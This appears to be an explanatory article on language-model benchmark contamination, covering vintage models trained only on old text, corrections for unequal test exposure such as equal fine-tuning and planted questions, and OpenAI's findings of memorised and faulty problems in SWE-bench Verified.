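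The first digital computers came after 1930, so a programming language should be entirely new to talkie. Levine and colleagues used the short Python problems in HumanEval to test whether such a model could learn one from a prompt. Each prompt contained several randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the problem. They gave these prompts to pairs of models trained with increasing amounts of computing. In each pair, one model was trained on old text and the other on the web.

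The vintage models did far worse than their twins but improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. Talkie solved this by repeating the encoding line with a minus sign in place of the plus sign.

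### What 100 attempts measure

Levine and colleagues gave each model 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. This measure is called pass@100. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of being right, then the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt therefore has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. The measure suits weak models, which might score close to zero on a single attempt. It can show that an ability is beginning to appear, but a high score doesn't mean the ability is reliable.

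A benchmark's pass@100 is an average over its problems, so very different success rates per attempt can produce the same score. A score of 20% could come from a model that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, or from one that has a 0.22% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model would score 20% and the second 0.22%.

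The number of attempts also affects how much the decoding example shows. Levine and colleagues think the example suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. But suppose that talkie tended to copy the encoding line with one symbol changed at random, and that the change happened to be the right one in 2% of attempts. At least one attempt would then be correct 87% of the time, even if talkie didn't understand inverses. The wrong attempts could help distinguish between these explanations. If the minus sign appears in the right place far more often than other single changes do, talkie has probably connected decoding with reversing the shift.

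A no-context control would help to interpret the scores, but the announcement gives no results without the example functions. The modern twin also differs from talkie in more than its knowledge of code, since web text is cleaner and covers different subjects. A third model, trained on web text with all programming removed, would show how much of the gap comes from code itself.

Even so, talkie's few successes are unusually good evidence of learning from a prompt. When a current model writes a line of Python, it may be drawing on millions of similar lines in its training data. If no code leaked into talkie's training data, talkie can only have learned Python's notation from the examples in the prompt, although it could have learned about addition, lists and ciphers from old books.

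### Later facts in old text

Keeping later facts out of old text has proved difficult, because a library may record the wrong date for a document or an old book may contain a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a program that detects phrases too modern for a document's supposed date, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could still give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The version with 13 billion weights can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

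Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took further precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a corpus of 54 billion tokens. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and fragments of web-page code. Some facts from after 1913 still got through. They traced two of these, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that had started before 1913. The library catalogue dated each series by its first year, so the filter also let in later volumes.

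They measured leakage in several vintage models by asking about 1,744 historical events and having another model judge the answers. Under the looser of two criteria, an answer had to add correct information about the event but did not need the right year. The chat version of talkie met this criterion for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones. The better-informed chat version of TypewriterLM met it for 20.3% and 0.6%.

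The figures for later events are low partly because these models recall little in general. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as easily as legitimate ones, about 3% of the later events must have been in its training data (0.6 / 20.3). The same calculation gives 1.7% for talkie. The true shares could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in few documents and is harder to recall, or lower, because a lucky guess can count as a correct answer.

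A second test measures how many bits per byte a model needs to encode descriptions of events, with a higher number meaning that the model predicts the text less well. Both research teams found that this number rises around a vintage model's cutoff. In Luo and colleagues' test, it stayed roughly flat for a modern Llama model. This shows that the cutoff affected what the models learned, but an average over many events can easily hide a few leaks.

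Leaked text about later history does little harm to a test of programming, because reading about the Civil Rights Act doesn't teach a model Python. Leaked code would be a serious problem, and computer text does get into historical collections, as shown by the fragments of web pages that Luo and colleagues removed. But Python looks nothing like the prose of 1930, so searching for it should be much easier than searching for reworded problems in Olmo 3's data.

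### Bad scans and modern teachers

Old text also contains errors, because every page had to pass through character-recognition software, which often garbles it. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" became "e^merald ^reen". Levine and colleagues compared models trained on such scans with models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. For the same amount of computing, the models trained on scans reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would defeat the purpose of training only on old text.

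As a result, vintage models are weak for their size, though less so than standard benchmarks suggest. Luo and colleagues examined this with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense about how an everyday scene continues. They first removed questions about modern subjects, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the rest in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table shows accuracy with each wording.

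| Model | Text up to | Weights | Modern wording | Old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Talkie trails the modern Qwen3-4B by 15 points with modern wording and by less than two with old-fashioned wording. A vintage model can therefore score low on a modern test because the wording is unfamiliar. But talkie has three times as many weights as Qwen3-4B, so it is still weak for its size. Similarly, when Levine and colleagues compared talkie with its twin, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were close on basic language and number skills.

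Post-training raises another difficulty, because there are no chat transcripts from 1930. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs based on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this shapes talkie's behaviour in modern ways, and the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after the training.

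Luo and colleagues controlled the data more tightly, allowing an answer into TypewriterLM's post-training only if every word came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still used modern models to help write some of the questions and choose which examples to keep. A tester can avoid this problem by using the base model, which has had no post-training. The base model can only continue text, but that is enough for few-shot prompts.

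### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test for a vintage model. A developer would train it on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with a model trained on text from before 1900. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Hla described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and looked for signs of quantum mechanics and relativity in the model's explanations. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. In one reply, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its attempts failed, and it often imitated the language of old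 physics books without connecting the ideas.

Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because someone who knows the answer chose the hints, and one of them, the lift, was one of Einstein's own key ideas. Training could supply further hints. According to Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 had trained on some text from after 1900, so he started the physics version from a stricter base model. He gave that version extra training on old physics texts, followed by post-training that ended with a reinforcement learning stage called "discovery RL". If grading in such a stage draws on modern physics, the rewards can steer a model towards the modern answer even when the corpus contains no modern documents.

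The failures are no easier to interpret, because the model has only 3.3 billion weights and was trained on a small corpus. A cutoff of 1900 also leaves out physics that Einstein knew. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. That text includes Lorentz's work on electrons but not special relativity.

Rediscovering a theory also requires more than learning it from a prompt, so a model that fails to invent relativity might still be able to learn it from a good explanation. A researcher could test this by putting an introductory chapter on special relativity in the prompt and asking for the length of a moving rod or the delay of a moving clock. A control without the chapter would show whether any of the theory had leaked into the training data. The test would not work on a current model, because its training data already includes hundreds of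 such chapters.

### What small models can show about large ones

Vintage models may soon become more capable. In April, Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 during the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. As of early December, no vintage model larger than talkie seems to have appeared.

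Current models use far more training data and compute than talkie. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that measure, GPT-3, which dates from 2020, took about 16 times as much compute as talkie. Laguna M.1 trained on more than 100 times as many tokens as talkie.

The effect of this gap on the results is hard to predict because studies of model size have reached different conclusions. Pan and colleagues found that only large models learned new pairings of labels well from a prompt, which suggests that talkie's results understate what a larger model could learn. Raventós and colleagues found that a larger network needed more varied training before it solved new tasks, because it could memorise more of the old ones. A successful test on a small model with known data therefore shows that this kind of learning is possible, but a failure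 is weak evidence about larger models.

Models with more recent cutoffs avoid some of these problems because much recent text was digital from the start and needs no scanning. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish vintage models, describes several families with recent cutoffs, including ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. Songrun He and colleagues built these two in 2025, in yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. They are meant for testing forecasts, for example in finance, with a model that was not trained on text about the outcome.

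A tester could use such a family to study a smaller step than the one from 1930 to Python. Apple released the Swift programming language in 2014. A model from 2013 may have read plenty of code but nothing about Swift, so comparing its scores with and without a Swift tutorial in the prompt would show how much it learned from the tutorial. Giving the 2016 version the same two prompts would show how much earlier exposure adds. But these models are small too, and the largest in any of the yearly families has 4 billion weights, according to Luo and colleagues.

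With frontier models, researchers can instead use problems that nobody has solved, since no training corpus can contain the solution. Zhang Jiaxin describes one such case from May 2026, when AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions, though he adds that it also drew together ideas from the existing literature. The model can't have recalled a published solution, but without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell how closely its argument resembled something in that data.

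## Adjusting scores when models had different exposure

Most language models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with tests, according to *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which urges developers to report them. People still have to choose between these models, so researchers have tried to adjust the scores, either by giving every model the same exposure or by estimating how much exposure raised each score and subtracting that amount.

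### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, even if the training data contains no test questions. Some developers mix instructions and answers into their pretraining text. Others, including the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, try several mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method of ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and training on the closest ones.

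This kind of training can raise *n* in the equation for *S* even when *e* is zero, so removing leaked questions from a test does not correct for it.

To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They split the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about then began to mention such practices. They also had to allow for differences in training compute, so they fitted this formula to the scores:

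accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

Here *r* is the accuracy of guessing, *C* is the model's pretraining compute, and *c* is the point on the log scale where models start to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate a newer model is than an older one with the same compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

### Giving every model the same preparation

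To correct for different exposure, the researchers trained every model on the test task before testing it. They fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance to well above it. The remaining gap between newer and older models was half a point on both tests and was not statistically significant.

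Suppose model A scores 70% on a test of 1,000 questions and model B scores 60%. After both train on the same practice questions, A scores 72% and B scores 71%, so A's lead falls from 10 points to 1. The standard error of the difference is about two points if the two scores are independent, so the remaining lead could easily be due to chance. If A had scored 78% instead, its seven-point lead would have come from something the practice did not supply.

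To check whether preparation explained the gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the newer models. Further fine-tuning of both groups cut the lead to 0.6 points.

They also changed the format of the questions. A multiple-choice prompt lists all the options, and the model answers with a letter. A cloze prompt contains only the question, and the tester counts as the model's answer the option whose text the model rates as the most probable continuation. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

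| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The gap between newer and older models also nearly disappeared on MMLU when the questions were in cloze form. The newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions but knew no more than the older ones. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation, since a memorised answer should help in either format.

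The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because there is no such comparison of formats. If newer models had learned to reason about arithmetic during pretraining, 600,000 practice problems might teach older models the same skill, and the gap would close. In that case, the newer models' advantage would have been real but easy to reproduce. The method also assumes that the models were fine-tuned for long enough that more practice would add little. Otherwise, models that started with more practice would still be ahead.

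### Model families and sudden jumps

Equal preparation also changed how families of models compared. Beforehand, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with similar compute, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. Qwen's developers had included instruction data in pretraining, while Pythia's training text probably contained little that resembled the tests. Afterward, scores in all three families followed very similar trends as compute increased. Across all 56 models, the adjustment moved a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

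The adjustment also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each level of compute, with and without the newer models, and measured the area between the two lines. After the adjustment, that area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Such a chart doesn't show some practical progress, however. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B for similar training compute, and it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the weights.

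The same data is also relevant to emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, small models score no better than guessing, and accuracy then climbs quickly with scale. The researchers fine-tuned the older models and estimated at several stages how much pretraining compute a model needed to beat guessing. The last column shows the share of variation in accuracy explained by a linear fit on the logarithm of compute.

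| Practice questions | Compute needed to beat guessing (operations) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 95% |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23, from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which also accounts for the model's confidence in each option. This makes all-or-nothing scoring, which some researchers had blamed for such jumps, a less likely explanation. A more likely one is that small models have learned some of the answers but can't yet handle the multiple-choice format, so their scores stay at chance. On GSM8K, the threshold fell by a factor of 17 after training on 320,000 problems, but a straight line still explained only 86%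 of the variation.

A sudden rise in a score is therefore weak evidence that larger models have acquired a new ability. Smaller models may already have the ability but be unable to show it in the test's format.

### How to choose the preparation

Equal preparation worked less well on some newer benchmarks. It eliminated the newer models' lead on MuSR and nearly eliminated it on GPQA, but on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, whereas most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the lead after preparation was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

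This is a plausible fix, but if one model still leads after the practice, a tester can always say that the practice did not suit the test and look for other practice that removes the lead. Choosing the practice material before seeing any scores would prevent this.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

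Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one solved example. Reinforcement learning on that example first teaches the model the format. The model then answers the benchmark's questions many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, without using the answer key. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in reasoning beat the original by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel trained all the models this way, the gap almost vanished. However, models that had learned from the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

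Training on the test questions, even without the answers, is a form of exposure. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and found almost the same accuracy on both halves. This rules out simple memorisation, but practice can raise scores on both halves of a benchmark without improving the wider skill, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with MuSR. Majority voting can also reinforce a mistake. In a test of medical diagnosis, a model that had skipped the solved example ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

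The largest test of equal preparation so far is Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, which covers 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned every model on that benchmark's own training questions. They then measured how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were better, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

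The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ordered 88% of model pairs the same way after preparation, up from 76%. This suggests that the adjusted scores measure something more general than skill at one test. However, the researchers had dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as too many models failing to improve, so the method may work less well on benchmarks that haven't been screened this way. They also tested only models with at most 14 billion weights.

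Computing time is another obstacle. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 GPU hours to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them. A tester must also be able to change a model's weights, which rules out many commercial models. In an earlier version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) also say that suitable practice data may not exist, and that it would be hard to correct for a developer's private practice data.

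### Estimating what leaked questions added

Equal preparation is meant to correct for practice on a task. One way to correct for leaked test questions is to compare each model's accuracy on the original questions and on paraphrases. Paraphrasing can make questions harder for every model, so *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) subtracts the drop in accuracy of a clean base model. On HellaSwag, clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases, which would have looked like severe contamination without this correction. The corrected drop averaged 18.7 points in models trained on leaked tests. It was about zero in models trained only on a benchmark's official practice questions, so this check does not detect training on the test task.

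Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers contaminate their own training data on purpose, in known amounts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer chooses some test questions at random, adds them to the training data a known number of times, and keeps others out.
2. After training, the developer computes a familiarity score for each of these questions from the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. A fitted curve converts this score into *p*, the probability that the question was in the training data.
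3. The developer uses the curve to estimate *p* for the rest of the benchmark, where exposure is unknown.
4. A second model helps to estimate *c*, the chance that the first model would have answered a question correctly without exposure.

If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average over all questions of

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

A simpler version skips *c* and gives less weight to questions with a high *p*. Suppose that 30 of 100 questions leaked and the model gets all of them right, along with 35 of the other 70. Its raw score is 65%. If *p* identifies the leaked questions perfectly, the simpler version ignores them and gives 35/70 = 50%. That is correct if the leaked questions were as hard as the rest. But if they were so hard that the model would have solved only three of them without the leak, its true score is 38%. The full version gives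 38% if *c* is 0.1 for the leaked questions.

Wei and colleagues tested this on pairs of models with 8 billion weights. The models in each pair had the same training, except that one also saw test questions, so the other model's accuracy was the target for the corrected score. Each simulated test had 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

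| Leaked questions | No correction | Simple version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, seen once | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, seen 16 times | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, seen 64 or 256 times | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, seen 64 or 256 times | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, seen 64 or 256 times | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full version works very well when repeated questions leaked at random. When only easy questions leaked, it makes a nearly correct score much less accurate, and when only hard ones leaked, it leaves a large error. A developer who doesn't know which questions leaked can't be sure which row of the table applies.

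Ten planted questions were enough to fit the curve in the simple version. Planting Wikipedia passages instead helped in most cases when contamination was heavy, so developers might not have to plant questions from every benchmark. Estimating *c* takes several hundred clean questions.

The experiment covered only exact copies, and a curve fitted to those may miss the effect of paraphrases. Wei and colleagues also treat any gain that spreads from leaked questions to others as genuine generalisation and leave it in the score, so the method would not correct for shallow generalisation. Only developers can plant the questions, and they must do so before training ends, so nobody can apply the method to a finished model that has none. Developers who do plant questions could give the list to outside auditors.

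### When the average is right but the answers are not

Another approach tries to suppress memorised answers while the model writes, without changing the training data. Researchers usually judge such methods by whether the contaminated model's average score returns to that of a clean model. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) object in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that errors on different questions can cancel out in the average. Suppose a clean model solves each of two questions half the time, while the repaired model solves one 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both average 50%, but the repaired model is off by 30 points on each question.

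The researchers fine-tuned a clean Llama 2 model further on half of the GSM8K test, then applied several repair methods. They used 50 attempts per question to estimate how often each model solved it, then averaged the absolute differences from the clean model. They also calculated a version that groups questions by how often the clean model solves them and weights each group equally. The table shows the results in percentage points.

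| Repair method | Gap in average score | Average gap per question | Grouped gap per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| LNE-blocking | 2.4 | 18.8 | 29.3 |
| RailCap | 7.3 | 16.3 | 19.1 |

LNE-blocking, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, nearly matches the clean model's average score. But its scores on individual questions are still far from the clean model's, as are those of their new method, RailCap. Chance explains only a small part of these gaps, because two sets of 50 attempts by the same clean model differed by 4.1 points per question.

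How badly LNE-blocking failed depends on how the questions are weighted. It halved the gap when every question counted equally but barely reduced the grouped gap. Hou and colleagues prefer the grouped gap because the clean model fails most questions, so under equal weighting, a repair that made the model fail every question would look fairly good.

Errors that cancel out may be acceptable to a tester who wants only an average score on this benchmark, but not to one who wants to know which kinds of problem a model can solve or whether it learned a particular rule. The same caution applies to planted questions, because Wei and colleagues judged their corrections by the average score. Real models also rarely have an otherwise identical version, trained without the test questions, against which to check the corrected scores.

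### Whether preparation is legitimate

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and it became normal practice. Developers usually adapt base models before using them, so a comparison after adaptation may be closer to what a buyer needs.

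Others think that such preparation spoils the test. When Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its leaderboard of open models in 2024, its team complained that some newer models had possibly trained on benchmark data or very similar data, so some scores no longer reflected general performance. Chollet's argument that developers can produce skill at a fixed task with enough training data leads to the same objection.

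Which view is right depends on what the score is for. If a company wants a model to classify legal documents, practice on legal documents is a legitimate way to prepare it. But if the benchmark is meant to represent many tasks that nobody has prepared for, a score obtained after practice no longer indicates how well a model would do on those tasks. Giving every model the same practice makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fix this problem. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, makes a similar distinction for users. Ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while scores after equal preparation show which one adapts best to new training data.

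Neither ranking shows which model learns best from a prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may use 100,000 examples, whereas a prompt may contain only eight. A model could learn well from one and poorly from the other. Fine-tuning on the task also teaches the model what it is supposed to learn from the prompt in a test of in-context learning.

A tester could still prepare every model equally for the answer format alone. Before a test on the Kalamang grammar book, for example, the tester could give each model the same practice with that style of translation question, using languages it can already translate. Differences in familiarity with the format would then distort the comparison less when the tester runs the Kalamang test with its usual no-context control.

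## What a test score supports about generalisation

If a model repairs 80 of 100 faults that evaluators took from well-known open-source programs, one could conclude that it can repair such faults now, that it would do as well on a company's private code, or that it could learn an unfamiliar programming language from a manual. Each of these claims about the model's capability needs its own evidence.

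### Present ability, new tasks and new skills

Recall can be enough to support a claim about present ability. If the model fixes a program by recalling a repair that someone wrote in 2019, the program still works. A claim about new tasks requires *n*, the accuracy on items the model has not seen, and those items must resemble the work it will do later. Showing that the model can learn a skill from a prompt requires comparing its results with and without the teaching material. The 80 repairs include no such comparison, so they are not evidence for or against this claim.

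A model can learn from a prompt even if it scores poorly on a test. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, could barely program, but the few correct programs it wrote were good evidence that it could learn from a prompt.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a pass because the answers were on the web. A model can help someone with a known weapon by recalling information from training, even if the pass is weak evidence about novel weapons. A failure can also be less reassuring if the evaluator tested only the model unaided, because a user can put papers and manuals in the prompt, and a model that learns well from them may then succeed.

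Even when a test is meant to measure only what a model can do now, a score that comes from recall supports claims only about the questions on that test. A model that has memorised the correct letters in a multiple-choice test about laboratory work may still be unable to guide anyone through an experiment.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

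One of Bean and colleagues' examples is the AIME, the mathematics competition whose reworded questions got into Anthropic's training data. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do with awkward numbers, even if the model has never seen the questions. Bean and colleagues also consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but find it much less clear that success on it shows "logical reasoning". They recommend testing side skills separately, such as following a strict answer format, so that a failure in one of these isn't mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

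### What system cards report about contamination

Some developers now estimate how much recall contributed to a score. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview does this for BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With search tools, the model scored 86.9%. Some answers had leaked online and had probably entered the pretraining data, so Anthropic asked the questions again without tools or extended reasoning, and the model got 24.0% right. In some long responses it was working towards the answer by deduction, so Anthropic also looked only at responses of up to 5,000 tokens. Of these, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation.

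Suppose that the model had memorised 15.1% of all the questions and got every one of them right in the main test. Its accuracy on the rest would be

(86.9 − 15.1) / (100 − 15.1) = 84.6%

Memorised answers would then have raised the score by only about two points. But a model that cannot answer without tools may still have retained enough from training to search in the right place or recognise the answer when it finds it. A test without tools would not measure this benefit.

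The card treats other benchmarks differently. According to *SWE-bench*, a page in an online summary of the card, a Claude model estimated the probability that each program repair came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. If the check flagged a problem for any model, Anthropic removed that problem from every model's score. Mythos Preview kept its lead no matter how strict the filter was. This is good evidence that copied repairs don't explain the lead, but the filter would probably miss repairs where a model recalled a hidden requirement and wrote its own code to meet it.

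Anthropic wrote 100 altered questions for CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. *Section 6*, another page of the summary, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions. With only 100 questions, the second score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which could easily hide a small benefit from memorisation. Much of the material in MMMU-Pro, a test with images, was in the training data, and equally difficult variants were hard to make. *Benchmark Contamination* reports that Anthropic left that score out.

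*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites two much shorter warnings, both footnotes about signs of memorisation in programming benchmarks, from the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A buyer can infer from such a footnote that *e*, the share of items the model has seen, is above zero, but not how large it is.

### How OpenAI probed SWE-bench Verified

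For 18 months, developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of models' programming ability. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having engineers select 500 problems from an older benchmark. Each problem gives the model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the fix. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Some tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

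OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explains why the company stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. An early reason for concern was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The fault report did not explicitly specify it, but the model's reasoning included the possibility that the setting might have been added around version 4.1.

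OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models about every problem. It gave GPT-5 the problem's ID, description, original repair and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its approach, the instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the problem had appeared. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

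| Model | What the published prompt revealed | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The ID and part of the description | The two lines of code that the repair added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The ID and the subject of the change | The file, the function, a comment and four lines of code that the repair deleted |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The ID | Details of the description and the repair, including the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers |

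OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. The Gemini example is the most convincing, because nothing in an ID such as "django__django-11099" indicates that the problem concerns usernames.

The other two are less clear. GPT-5.2 reproduced the added lines word for word but put them too early in the function, where they would reject anyone who logs in with an email address instead of a username. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted code that was in the project before the repair. This shows that Opus could recall the project's code in detail, and perhaps which lines had changed, but it gives Opus little extra information because every model receives that code during the test.

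OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, so the probe shows that exposure occurred but not how much it raised any score.

### Tests that reject correct work

The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems themselves. It chose 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

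In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name the description didn't include, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't cover. For instance, one original repair fixed three faults, but the description mentioned only one.

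The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If models could pass them only by guessing or remembering the hidden requirements, a model that did neither could score at most 83.6%, and a model that scored 90% must have done one or the other. A leaked repair helps most on these problems because it supplies what the description leaves out. OpenAI reports evidence that models which had seen the problems were more likely to solve them for this reason.

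Faulty grading can make models look much less capable than they are. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six benchmarks. Most of the reviewed answers that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of unclear questions, mistakes in the answer key or grading errors. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

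An audit should also include answers that passed. Reviewers who look only at failures, as OpenAI's did in February, will find tests that are too strict but are likely to miss those that are too lenient.

### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In its probe, OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. But in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. Software agents and a researcher identified 200 broken problems, while human engineers identified 249.

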